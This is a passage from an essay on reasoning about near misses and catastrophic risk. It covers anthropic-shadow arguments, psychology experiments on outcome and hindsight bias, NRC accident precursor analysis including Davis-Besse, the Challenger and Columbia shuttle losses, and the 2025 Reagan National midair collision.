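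The 52 per cent figure depends heavily on the choice of reference class. The commenter pointed out that including everyone who has ever lived would bring the self-sampling answer close to the other one. For example, if each world had ten times as many people in the past as it had before the danger struck, belief in competence would rise to about 87 per cent. It is hard to see why people who died centuries ago should affect the evidence about nuclear safety so much, and the commenter took this as a reason to distrust the self-sampling assumption.

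Even that assumption does not always produce a shadow. In a comment on Rose's post, Trammell considered a single planet that lasts for at most two periods, with one observer in each. The risk of extinction after the first period is equally likely to be 50 or 10 per cent. An observer in the second period should lower the probability of the higher risk from 50 to about 36 per cent. Both assumptions give this answer if the reference class includes the observers in both periods.

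Lukas Finnveden replied that the two rules give different answers if there are two such planets. The self-sampling answer becomes 38.5 per cent, while the self-indication answer stays at 35.7. Trammell traced the difference to the doomsday argument, which holds that we should expect fewer people in the future because otherwise it would be surprising to find ourselves so early in history. Finnveden found this persuasive, and thought a real shadow would probably need a reference class limited to people at the same stage of their civilisation's history. Crisford had reached much the same conclusion, and added that nobody has explained what the "same stage" would mean on planets with different histories.

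### Disasters that leave survivors

The shadow is weak for disasters that most people would survive, because plenty of them would be there to record what happened. This is true even with the self-sampling assumption and its narrow reference class. Let a be the chance of getting through all the crises without a war, and s the share of people who would survive a war. Among everyone alive afterwards, the share who find that no war happened is

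a / (a + (1 − a)s)

The table applies this to the ten crises and shows how strongly a peaceful record favours a 1 per cent risk of war in each crisis over a 25 per cent risk.

| Share of people who would survive a war | Likelihood ratio for the lower risk |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 |
| 5% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 8.9 |
| 90% | 14.7 |
| Everyone | 16 |

Even if a war would have killed half of humanity, peace is still fairly strong evidence that the risk was lower. Buck Shlegeris, who wrote the dialogue, thought a nuclear war would quite probably have left survivors, so he accepted that the absence of a war counted against his pessimism. He also said he didn't really know how to reason about selection effects like this.

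Another commenter noted that no man-made disaster has ever killed 10 per cent of humanity. Nine people in ten would have survived to report one, so a selection effect can hardly explain why the record contains none. The argument doesn't apply to a danger that would kill either everyone or almost no one, because we would then expect to see no medium-sized disasters however high the risk.

According to another comment, Anders Sandberg, one of Ćirković's co-authors, said in a podcast that allowing for observer selection changes the estimated risk of nuclear war by less than a factor of two, partly because of the near-miss record. The commenter didn't know of any written version of the calculation, so it is hard to assess. An effect of that size would be consistent with a war that left many survivors.

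### Estimates from much longer records

The dispute matters most for dangers that could end all life, for which scientists have very long records. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued in Nature that the fact that life has survived for nearly four billion years does not show that such dangers are rare. If intelligent observers take at least that long to evolve, they will find a long safe past even if a typical region of space is sterilised every thousand years.

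Tegmark and Bostrom therefore looked for evidence that would avoid the problem. They considered, among other dangers, vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of the present state of space that would destroy every planet in its path. If it happened often, most observers should live on planets that formed early, before it reached them. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded from this, with 95 per cent confidence, that such events are on average at least 2.5 billion years apart.

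Thomas applies his earlier argument to this estimate, in which Tegmark and Bostrom take the evolution of observers as given and use only the Earth's late formation as evidence. The fact that observers evolved at all is also evidence that such events are rare. With all the evidence included, their model gives the same answer as simply noting that no such event has happened here in 13.7 billion years, and the lower limit on the average gap between events becomes about 4.5 billion years. Trying to avoid the shadow therefore changed the limit by less than a factor of two, and the risk in any one century is extremely small with either figure. Even without a shadow, people can take too much comfort from long survival, as Adrian Kent showed with the example of the Moon in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*.

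In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the 200,000 years that Homo sapiens has existed to put a limit on the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes. They concluded that it is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. If it were 1 in 14,000, the species would have had less than a one in a million chance of lasting this long. At 1 in 87,000, it would have had about a 10 per cent chance.

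They also considered whether a species needs a long safe period before its members can study their own past. If that period had to last the full 200,000 years, their correction would make the record uninformative, because any species able to ask the question would have survived that long. Thomas replies that scientists had to discover this long history by studying fossils and rocks. Jill could use that discovery to estimate the risk to humans, and so can humans. Thomas shows that when the model includes all the evidence, the correction disappears and the original estimates stand.

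*A Pin and a Balloon*, a later defence of the shadow, estimates that in most plausible cases the shadow would shorten the Earth's habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100, which would still leave millions of years. It argues that the shadow matters mainly because we would be more likely to live in a world where a natural catastrophe is long overdue and a small human action could trigger it, as a pin bursts an overfilled balloon. The paper's main example is runaway global warming.

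If Thomas is right, the Earth's long survival is no evidence for this kind of fragility. The idea also requires a danger that builds up over time, like the pressure in a balloon, because an event with the same chance every year can never be overdue. Climate scientists can investigate directly whether the climate is close to such a threshold by working out how much warming it would take to cross it.

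## Experiments on how people judge near misses

Probability theory can show how much a near miss should change someone's beliefs. Psychologists have tested what people actually conclude from one, usually by giving different groups the same story with different endings.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a project to launch an unmanned spacecraft. The manager was short of time and had skipped an investigation of a possible design flaw and a review by colleagues. Each participant read one of three endings. In the success, nothing went wrong. In the near miss, the flaw caused a problem after launch, but the sun happened to be in a position that let the craft keep sending data. In the failure, the same problem occurred, but the sun was in the wrong position and the mission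 was lost.

Participants gave the manager similar ratings after the near miss and the success, and significantly worse ones after the failure. Yet the near miss and the failure involved the same decisions and exposed the same flaw. They differed only in the position of the sun, which the manager didn't control, so both are equally strong evidence about whether the manager was careful or careless. If anything, participants had reason to rate the manager lower after the near miss than after the success, because the near miss showed that the flaw was real. They may have seen a small difference between those two endings that the experiment didn't detect.

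### Judging a decision by its result

Outcome bias also appears when nobody has had a near miss. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) asked undergraduates to judge a physician's decision to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. In one version the man recovered, and in another he died. The students knew everything the physician had known, yet they rated the physician's thinking as better when the patient lived.

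Baron and Hershey found the same pattern in gambles for money. Students also rated a choice more highly if the option the gambler had turned down would have gone badly. When asked, participants generally said that results should not affect such ratings, but their own ratings depended on the results. Aiyer and colleagues (2023) repeated the first experiment with several hundred people and found the bias again.

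Judging the decision by its result was a mistake in this case because the students already knew the risk. Outside the laboratory, observers seldom know what a surgeon knew, and a surgeon whose patients keep dying is probably worse than one whose patients live. People may be applying a habit that usually helps them to a case where they learn nothing new from the result.

### Riskier choices after a lucky escape

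In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley had students choose between safer and riskier ways of operating a simulated Mars rover. They paid the students according to their results, which gave them a reason to choose carefully. All the students saw data on how often the equipment failed, but only one group also read a paragraph about a near miss. The students who read about the near miss were more likely to choose the riskier option.

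A riskier choice isn't always worse, because it may bring a larger reward. But if the near miss added no real information, the two groups should have made the same choices. So it matters how much a careful reader could have learned from the extra paragraph. Suppose engineers put the chance of wheel failure at 20 per cent because wheels had failed on 10 of 50 earlier drives. Three more drives without a failure would reduce the estimate to 10/53, or 19 per cent, which would rarely justify a different decision.

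Dillon and Tinsley considered whether participants had updated their beliefs in this way, and concluded that people felt less at risk without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. They speculated that the feeling comes from associations, such as the memory of a harmless storm, while people calculate the probability by following rules.

Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, found the same pattern with hurricanes. People who had information about an earlier near miss were less likely to say they would buy flood insurance. This was true of both the general public and people with a special interest in risk and natural disasters. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, a press release on the research, some participants chose no insurance.

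In a second experiment, participants decided whether to evacuate before a hurricane. Dillon and colleagues varied the stated probability of damage, and near-miss information still strongly affected the decisions, so the effect was not limited to one level of risk.

Robin Dillon later wrote in *Close encounters* that a near miss probably changes people's sense of the danger or of how bad the consequences would be, rather than their estimate of how likely the event is. If so, repeating the odds may not be enough to make people prepare. In a later hurricane experiment by the same researchers, people who read about a harmless near miss became more optimistic in general, which partly explained why they took fewer precautions. Their general willingness to take risks did not change.

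### Disasters that didn't occur and disasters that almost did

Some near misses make people more careful, and this can depend on how the story is worded. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur tend to think the system is resilient, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened tend to think the system is vulnerable. Researchers call these resilient and vulnerable near misses, but the labels describe how people interpret an event, not how well the defences worked, so an escape due entirely to luck can still be called "resilient".

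Tinsley and colleagues tested resilient and vulnerable near misses in three settings: a household that might have to evacuate, a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and a deep-water oil rig in a storm's path. Participants had different levels of real expertise. In all three settings, people took more risks after a resilient near miss, and a vulnerable one counteracted this effect.

A vulnerable near miss looks like a good warning partly because a resilient one is so misleading. In this line of research, people who learned of a vulnerable near miss took about as many precautions as people who learned of none. That is the right response if everyone already knows the probability of damage, since a lucky escape doesn't change it. But a safety officer who tells staff a frightening story may not make them more careful than they were before.

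Outside an experiment, nobody chooses the wording for people, so Dillon, Tinsley and Burns (2014), in *Near‐Misses and Future Disaster Preparedness*, studied how people come to see an event as a sign of resilience or vulnerability, and how this affects their later preparations. They concluded that the interpretation plays a critical part in what people do next. In Dillon's account, almost any near miss can be read either way, and visible harm leads people to read it as a sign of vulnerability. A hurricane that turns out to sea, for example, leaves no visible damage to suggest what it could have done.

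### When it is reasonable to feel safer

Feeling safer after a near miss is a mistake if the probability of disaster is known and fixed. In real life the probability is seldom known and fixed, and a near miss may give some evidence about how well the defences work.

Suppose David lives on the coast and thinks his roof is equally likely to be sound or weak. If a severe hurricane hits the house, a sound roof has a 5 per cent chance of coming off and a weak one a 40 per cent chance, so his initial estimate of the risk is 22.5 per cent. The table shows what he should think after three different escapes. The middle columns give the chance of each event for the two kinds of roof.

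| What happened | If the roof is sound | If the roof is weak | Belief that it is sound | Risk if a severe hurricane hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hurricane turned away | Same | Same | 50% | 22.5% |
| It hit, and the roof showed no strain | 91% | 40% | 69% | 16% |
| It hit, and the roof began to lift but held | 4% | 20% | 17% | 34% |

David still has his roof after each of these hurricanes, but he should feel safer after one, more worried after another and no different after the third. People commonly make the mistake of feeling safer regardless of why they escaped damage.

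The experiments mostly concern disasters avoided by luck, as when a hurricane turns away. Tinsley and colleagues defined near misses as good outcomes that depended on chance, and excluded last-minute heroic efforts. Their results show that people take too much comfort from luck, but not that people are wrong to take comfort from a safeguard that worked.

*Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness*, a recent paper, describes earlier research on aftershock warnings following the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California. Residents who had come through the first shock without much damage tended to expect little harm from later ones. This was partly reasonable, since aftershocks are usually weaker than the first shock, which their homes had withstood. But the first shock could have weakened a building without leaving visible damage.

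Participants in an experiment may also distrust the probability that researchers give them, as some people probably did with the odds of Pritchard's two bombs. Kunreuther and Pauly (2015), in *Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events*, partly addressed this by telling participants the chance of a hurricane and that it would stay the same from one period to the next. Over repeated rounds of buying insurance, 63 per cent behaved consistently with expected utility theory, in which people weigh each possible result by its probability. This suggests that many people can treat a known risk as fixed when told plainly that it is, although the experiment did not specifically test near misses.

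### Knowing how it ended

Knowing how a past crisis ended makes it hard to judge how dangerous it was. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after it has happened, while outcome bias affects how people judge the quality of a decision. Both can distort how people see a near miss.

Baruch Fischhoff (1975) gave five groups the same passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. He told one group nothing about how the war ended, and told each of the other four that it had ended in a different way. Everyone then estimated how likely each of the four possible endings had been, given the facts in the passage.

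| Ending | Average estimate if told no ending | Average estimate if told that this one happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Each ending seemed more likely to people who believed it had happened, although only one of the four could be true. In further experiments, Fischhoff asked people to give the answers that they, or other people, would have given without knowing the ending. They still gave it too high a probability. Chen and colleagues (2021) replicated this kind of hindsight bias.

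Hindsight bias should make the peaceful end of a crisis look more likely than it did at the time, and so lead people to underestimate the probability of war. It therefore can't explain why Julia Galef's figure of 25 per cent for many Cold War crises seemed too high. She might have given even higher figures if she hadn't known how the crises ended. One remedy is to show people the information available at the time but not the outcome, though this is hardly possible with famous events.

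### Why some losers "almost won"

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Carol Varey (1990) examined when people are willing to say that something almost happened. They distinguished two sources of belief about how likely an outcome was. A disposition is what people can infer from causes they knew beforehand, such as the strength of a football team. A propensity is what they infer from the event as it unfolds, such as a shot heading for the goal in the last minute.

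Kahneman and Varey argued that an outcome "almost" happened only if events showed a strong propensity towards it. A weak team that leads until the final minute and then loses almost won, even if its chance before the match was 5 per cent, whereas a much stronger team that loses 4–0 did not, even if its chance was 90 per cent. Their argument rests mainly on analysing how people think and talk about such cases, so it explains why an escape seems close but does not measure how dangerous it was.

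Suppose a technician recognises a false alarm within seconds, but he misses one in ten such alarms and nobody would correct his mistake. Another false alarm lasts an hour before a final check ends it, and that check fails only once in 1,000 times. The hour-long alarm would seem much closer to disaster, but the short one carried at least a hundred times the risk. *Simplicity Effects in the Experience of Near-Miss* (2011) reports that probability has relatively little to do with how strongly people experience a near miss.

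Near wins in gambling show the same gap between closeness and probability as near disasters. *The Near Miss Effect and the Framing of Lotteries* (2021) recounts the psychologist B. F. Skinner's 1953 claim that near wins encourage people to keep playing games of pure chance. Later research found that near wins on slot machines made people play longer. Makers of gambling machines and instant lotteries have exploited this by producing more near wins than would occur by chance. The Nevada Gaming Commission banned the practice in 1989.

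A near win on a slot machine does not help predict the next spin. *On the Counterfactual Nature of Gambling Near‐misses* discusses two of the explanations for why people keep playing after one. One is that a near win frustrates players and makes them try harder to get the reward. The other is that players mistake it for a sign of growing skill. In a game of skill, a near miss could be such a sign, because a darts player who keeps landing just outside the bullseye is probably more likely to hit it soon than someone who keeps hitting the wall.

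A gambler who nearly won expects to win, while a householder who was nearly flooded feels safe from floods, so both take more risk. Tinsley and colleagues' distinction may explain why their expectations differ. The gambler sees a win that almost happened, and the householder sees a flood that did not occur.

### Experts and the close calls that suit them

People with a theory of history have a further reason to accept or reject a close call. In the first study of a 1998 paper, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked professional observers of world politics about moments when a small change might have altered the course of history. The experts tended to reject possibilities that threatened theories they already used to explain the past. For example, someone who thought nuclear deterrence was robust had reason to deny that a Cold War crisis had nearly ended in war. Tetlock called this the "I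 was not almost wrong" defence.

In his second study, Tetlock found that experts whose own forecasts had failed welcomed close calls this time, using them as an "I was almost right" defence. An expert who had expected the Soviet Union to survive under hardliners, for example, could point to the attempted coup of August 1991 and say that it had nearly worked. Both tendencies were stronger in experts who scored high on a measure of preference for simple, definite explanations.

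Tetlock recognised that both responses can be reasonable. If an expert has good independent evidence that deterrence is robust, a story about one frightening night should not change their mind much. A single failure also doesn't prove that a forecast was bad. The pattern is suspicious because experts seem to ask for more evidence when a close call would count against their views than when it would support them. The two camps in Buck Shlegeris's dialogue could check themselves for this by stating, before they look at a newly released archive, what would count as a close call.

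The experts who were most willing to consider alternatives were also the most prone to a different mistake. Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow (2001) asked experts how likely the Cuban Missile Crisis had been, at successive points, to end peacefully or violently. When the experts had to divide the violent endings into more specific ones, such as a local or a wider war, the total probability they gave to violence rose. For some, the chances of peace and war then added up to more than 100 per cent.

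Detailed stories of how a war could have started can raise people's estimates of how likely it was, much as a long list of ways for a disaster to happen can raise estimates of its risk. Knowing that peace held lowers their estimates. We can't assume that the two errors cancel out.

### From hurricanes to unprecedented disasters

Most participants in these experiments read about an imaginary near miss. Evidence from real events is more mixed. In July 1996 Hurricane Bertha threatened South Carolina but struck North Carolina instead, and Hurricane Fran approached later that summer. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied whether people who had evacuated unnecessarily for Bertha were less willing to leave for Fran. Dillon reports that Dow and Cutter found no such "cry wolf" effect, and that the earlier evacuations had only a minor influence on people's decisions.

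Demuth, Lazrus and colleagues (2022) point out that studies of tornado warnings have reached conflicting conclusions about the effects of false alarms. Lindell and colleagues (2016) found that false alarms had no effect on people's intention to shelter, but Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people took less protective action in places with a higher rate of false alarms.

House prices suggest that a near miss can even increase people's fear. Hallstrom and Smith (2005) studied Lee County in Florida, which Hurricane Andrew missed in 1992. They estimated that the near miss lowered house values by at least 19 per cent in the parts of the county most exposed to storm damage. Buyers there knew what Andrew had done elsewhere in Florida, so they had a vivid example of the disaster they had escaped.

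Personal experience can have a similar effect, though surveys are harder to interpret. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?* surveyed agricultural students in Ireland, about a quarter of whom (106) had experienced a near miss or close call in the past year. Depending on the kind of risk, 78 to 91 per cent of these students reported a higher level of perceived risk. Their near misses may have made them more cautious, but students who do more dangerous work would also have more near misses and good reason to see farming as dangerous.

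These differences limit what the experiments can show about a nuclear war or another disaster without precedent. The false comfort people take from good luck could well apply to such disasters too, because it appeared in several settings and among people with relevant expertise. But people who escape a nuclear war can't see what a full-scale war would have done by looking at a ruined country next door, the way Lee County's buyers could look at the damage from Andrew. Without such an example, it is easier to see the near miss as a disaster that did not occur.

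The experiments also don't establish that an official is wrong to feel safer after a nuclear false alarm. Researchers who know the true probability of an event can identify an error when two groups' judgments depart from it, but nobody knows the probability of nuclear war. Many of the best-known escapes also involved a person who refused to act on bad information, a kind of rescue that Tinsley and colleagues excluded from their definition. In addition, groups usually make decisions about nuclear weapons, and Dillon says group decisions need further research. If some members see an event as proof of resilience and others see it as a warning, it isn't clear which view would prevail.

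How people interpret near misses also affects which ones get recorded. Jung (2021), in *Resilience vs. vulnerability*, studied radiation oncology staff, who can see the same near miss as a failure they avoided or one they nearly caused, and found that they don't report all near misses equally. Peter Madsen, a business professor, analysed problems during two decades of unmanned NASA flights. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) reports that NASA was less likely to record near misses as such in periods when it emphasised safety less. A fall in reported near misses could therefore mean that an organisation has become safer, or that its staff have started to see close calls as successes.

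## Industries that count both near misses and disasters

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, calculates how close an event came to disaster rather than relying on staff judgment. Its analysts take the barrier failures that occurred as given and work out the chance that the remaining barriers would have failed too. If that chance is high enough, they call the event a precursor.

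The Three Mile Island accident had an obvious precursor. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. Eighteen months later a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators made the same mistake, and part of the core melted. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program in 1979 in response to a September 1978 review of its risk assessment methods.

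### How precursor analysis works

Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power. Either of two diesel generators can replace it, and if both fail, a steam-driven pump can still cool the reactor. Each generator fails to start 1 time in 50, and the pump fails 1 time in 100. On this occasion the first generator fails and the second one starts. The analyst gives the first a failure probability of 1 but leaves the second at 1 in 50, even though it worked:

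1 × 1/50 × 1/100 = 1/5,000

An analyst who treated the second generator's success as certain would get zero for this event and for every other event that didn't end in a meltdown. The method therefore has built-in protection against outcome bias, but it still depends on the analyst noticing common-cause failures, such as contaminated fuel that could stop both generators.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes two kinds of event. When something disrupts a nuclear plant, such as a loss of outside power, analysts calculate the chance of damage to the reactor core given what happened. When equipment is out of order but nothing disrupts the plant, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. An event generally counts as a precursor if the chance or increase is at least 1 in a million, as an important precursor at 1 in 10,000 and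 as a significant one at 1 in 1,000.

American nuclear plants filed 165 event reports in 2024. According to Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, analysts screened out 141 and found nine precursors among the other 24. A tenth precursor came from an inspection, bringing the total for 2015 to 2024 to 74, the lowest for any ten-year period since the programme began.

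Two of those 74 precursors, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65 per cent of the total risk. On average, each carried nearly 70 times as much risk as one of the other 72. Preventing half of those 72 would have cut the count by almost half but the risk by less than a fifth.

The count also depends on the threshold for calling an event a precursor. For events that challenge a plant, the threshold can be higher than a 1 in a million chance of core damage, and it varies from plant to plant. In March 2024, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana led to a 6 in a million chance of core damage, but it did not count as a precursor because that was below the plant's threshold. A loss of outside power at South Texas in July did count, although the chance of core damage was lower, at 4 in a million.

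Hunter found no significant upward trend in any group of precursors and took this as a sign that the industry's risk management and the NRC's oversight were working. The evidence for that is thin, because two events accounted for most of the risk, so ten years of data would reveal only a very large change. The figures also show that emergency diesel generators were involved in 16 precursors in three years, which ties the programme's record.

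### The hole at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse was one of the programme's most serious cases. NRC's *Overview of Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* recounts that the plant shut down on 16 February 2002 for refuelling and an inspection of the nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. Three nozzles had cracked and were leaking. One came loose while workers were repairing it, and they found that the steel around it had corroded away. Nuclear Engineering International reported that 165 millimetres of carbon steel normally protected the top of the vessel. Only a thin stainless steel lining remained at the bottom of the cavity.

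That lining held in the reactor's high-pressure water over an area of about 16.5 square inches (106 square centimetres). The designers had included it to protect the vessel from corrosion and had not relied on it to contain the pressure. The crack had probably been leaking for six to eight years.

The plant had two other faults. If the lid had burst, the emergency pumps would first have drawn water from a tank and then recirculated the water that collected in a sump at the bottom of the building. Loose debris and unsuitable paint could have clogged the sump's screen. Debris that got through could have wrecked the high-pressure pumps, which had been vulnerable to it since the plant was built.

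NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) considered all three faults over the year before the discovery. Experts judged how fast the cracks and the cavity might have grown, and a model used their judgments to estimate the chance that the lid would have given way. The estimated chance was 17 per cent for a small break, 1.5 per cent for a medium one and 3 per cent for a large one. The usual chance of a large break is about 5 in a million a year.

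The path that contributed most to the risk began with a large break. The analysts gave the sump a 20 per cent chance of clogging after one, and the operators an 80 per cent chance of being unable to restore cooling if it did:

0.03 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0048

With the other paths included, the three faults raised the chance of core damage by 6 in 1,000 over the year. The analysts also modeled each fault separately.

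| Fault | Increase in the chance of core damage over one year |
|---|---|
| Corroded lid | 6 in 10,000 |
| Clogged sump | 1 in a million |
| Vulnerable pumps | 3 in a million |
| All three together | 6 in 1,000 |

Together, the faults were ten times as dangerous as the sum of their separate effects. A bad sump matters little in a plant whose lid is sound, because the plant will hardly ever need the sump. But part of the gap comes from the calculation for the lid alone, which used an old estimate that a clean sump almost never clogs. The NRC had come to suspect that this estimate was too optimistic.

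The figure of 6 in 1,000 is uncertain. Different assumptions about the lid gave results from 3 to 30 in 1,000. But every version that included all three faults gave at least 2 in 1,000, so Davis-Besse was a significant precursor in all of them.

*Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary of lessons from the Davis-Besse event, reports that the corrosion surprised the NRC and the industry, although two such cases had occurred in 1987. A task force concluded that the corrosion was preventable, because the NRC, the plant's owner and the industry had all failed to follow up what they knew from experience elsewhere. Precursor analysis can only assess faults that somebody has found, so for years the leak was missing from the official tally of risk and the plant appeared to be operating safely.

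### Updating the estimate without counting twice

The NRC's calculation measures how dangerous one event was, but not how much the event should change estimates of future accidents. Two papers from 1990 addressed this with Bayes's rule: *The analysis of accident precursors and near misses*, by the risk analysts Vicki Bier and Ali Mosleh, and *On the inclusion of precursor and near miss events in quantitative risk assessments*, by Stan Kaplan, who used the space shuttle as his example. The basic idea is to divide the path to an accident into steps, use the event to update the estimates for the steps it provides evidence about, and then multiply the estimates for all the steps together.

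Suppose a plant owner's knowledge is equivalent to having seen two power cuts in 20 years (r = 0.1 a year) and one failure in 50 starts of the single backup generator (p = 0.02). The estimated accident rate is 0.1 × 0.02, or 2 in 1,000 years. In the next year the power fails once and the generator starts. The estimate of r rises to 3/21 and that of p falls slightly, to 1/51, so this near miss raises the estimated accident rate to 2.8 in 1,000 years.

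Now suppose that the owner has records of 200 power cuts in 2,000 years of operation at similar plants, but has just installed a new type of generator and knows only as much about it as one failure in five starts would show. The estimated accident rate is 0.1 × 0.2, or 20 in 1,000 years. After the same near miss, r barely changes, but p falls from 1/5 to 1/6, so the estimated rate drops to about 17 in 1,000 years. People learn most from a near miss about whichever part of the path to an accident they knew least about, which here is the generator, so this time the near miss lowers the estimated risk.

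Adding up precursors is riskier than it looks, because analysts can count the same danger twice. Imagine 1,000 challenges, and an accident that happens only if barriers A and B both fail. A fails 1 time in 10 and B fails 1 time in 100, independently, so we should expect one accident. An analyst who collects the roughly 100 events in which A failed, and gives each a 1 in 100 chance of having become an accident, gets the right answer:

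100 × 1/100 = 1

An analyst who collects the roughly 10 events in which B failed, and gives each a 1 in 10 chance, also gets the right answer of one accident. But adding both sets together gives two, because each set was already a complete estimate of the same accident. The overestimate grows with the number of barriers.

Analysts can also count an event twice through the plant model. If they raise the model's failure rate for generators because one failed, the model's accident estimate already reflects that failure. Adding the event's precursor score to that estimate counts it again.

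### The space shuttle's margins

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and engineers had known since the second shuttle flight, in 1981, that the gas sometimes eroded them.

NASA officials treated this erosion as a measure of how much safety they had left. On one flight it had gone a third of the way through the ring's radius, and tests showed that a ring failed only when the cut was a full radius deep. They called this a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, argued against this in an appendix to its report. He wrote that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge has no safety factor,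 because the designers did not mean the beam to crack. Nobody had designed the O-rings to erode, either. The erosion was evidence that engineers did not understand the joint, and so could not know how deep the next cut would go.

Feynman also attacked the habit of accepting a risk because earlier flights had survived it. He wrote that in Russian roulette, the fact that "the first shot got off safely" is "little comfort for the next". If the player knows that the revolver has one bullet in six chambers and spins the cylinder each time, surviving the first shot doesn't change the risk of the next. If the player thinks the gun might be empty, surviving is weak evidence that it is, because survival is certain with an empty gun and has a 5/6 chance with one bullet, a likelihood ratio of only 1.2.

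Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a space shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. The first 24 flights all returned safely. That was almost certain under the managers' estimate and 79 per cent likely under the engineers', so it favoured the managers' estimate by less than 1.3 to 1. The loss of *Challenger* on the next flight favoured the engineers' estimate by 1,000 to 1. The programme ended in 2011 having lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

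The near misses were more informative than the clean record, but only when compared with the flights that had no O-ring damage. The night before the launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer worried that cold would stiffen the rings. The discussion focused on flights with O-ring damage, some of which had launched in warm weather, so the effect of temperature looked unclear. The commission later added the flights without damage. Of the 20 flights launched with the joints at 66°F (19°C) or above, three had damaged rings, while all four launched at 63°F (17°C) or below did. The air temperature when *Challenger* lifted off was 36°F (2°C). Applying Sandman's check for exploded tanks, which is to look at the tanks that didn't explode too, would have made the danger much clearer.

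The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records of the launch decision. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she found that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, although many people believed they had knowingly broken them to keep to the schedule. Each time the rings came back with damage that nobody had predicted, engineers analysed it, found a reason to regard it as an acceptable risk, and widened the range of damage they expected, so only worse damage would surprise them the next time. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. It is hard to detect from inside because each step looks like careful engineering.

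NASA redesigned the joint, but a similar pattern developed with another part. The shuttle's external fuel tank shed pieces of insulating foam, although the design requirements did not allow it. Foam came off on more than 80 per cent of the 79 missions for which investigators later found usable pictures. Since every shuttle had landed safely after being hit, managers came to see foam as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece struck one of the boosters, and NASA kept flying. On *Columbia*'s launch in January 2003, a piece from the same part of the tank struck the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing another seven people.

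Even a hundred harmless foam strikes would not have shown that foam was safe. By the rule of three, the loss rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. The earlier strikes were also a poor guide to the fatal one, because most of the foam had hit the tiles on the shuttle's underside, while the fatal piece hit the hard panels along the front edge of the wing. After the accident, investigators fired a piece of foam of about the same size at one of these panels at the speed of the original impact, and it made a hole roughly 40 centimetres across. NASA could have run this test before the accident, and would have learned more from it than from two decades of safe landings.

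### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, published its final report in February 2026. Axios' *D.C. helicopter, jet collision fueled by array of failures, NTSB say* (2026) summarised the cause as a combination of many smaller problems, each perhaps harmless alone.

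There were many records of close encounters near the airport. Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB's chairwoman, presented the investigators' analysis to Congress. The table gives the main counts from *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026).

| What the record covers | Period | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Airplanes and helicopters on two river routes, within 1,000 feet | January 2018 to February 2025 | 4,067 |
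| The same, within 500 feet | January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 |
| Airplanes and helicopters within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 390 a month |
| Cockpit systems ordering a pilot to avoid another aircraft near the airport | April 2023 to March 2025 | 15 a month |
| Pilots' reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes, in one reporting programme | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 |

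Near misses happened several hundred times a month or fewer than two times a month, depending on the definition. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, used a system that automatically flagged risky encounters and generated 874 preliminary reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. The FAA's reviewers, who mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, classed none of them as a near midair collision.

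The record of about 350 passes within 500 feet without a collision was little reassurance. It put an upper limit of roughly 0.9 per cent on the chance that such a pass ends in a collision. At 5.6 passes a month, the average that Homendy gave, that limit allows for more than one collision every two years. The count alone also could not show that Washington was worse than other airports, because the FAA had no standard definition of "too close" for comparing them.

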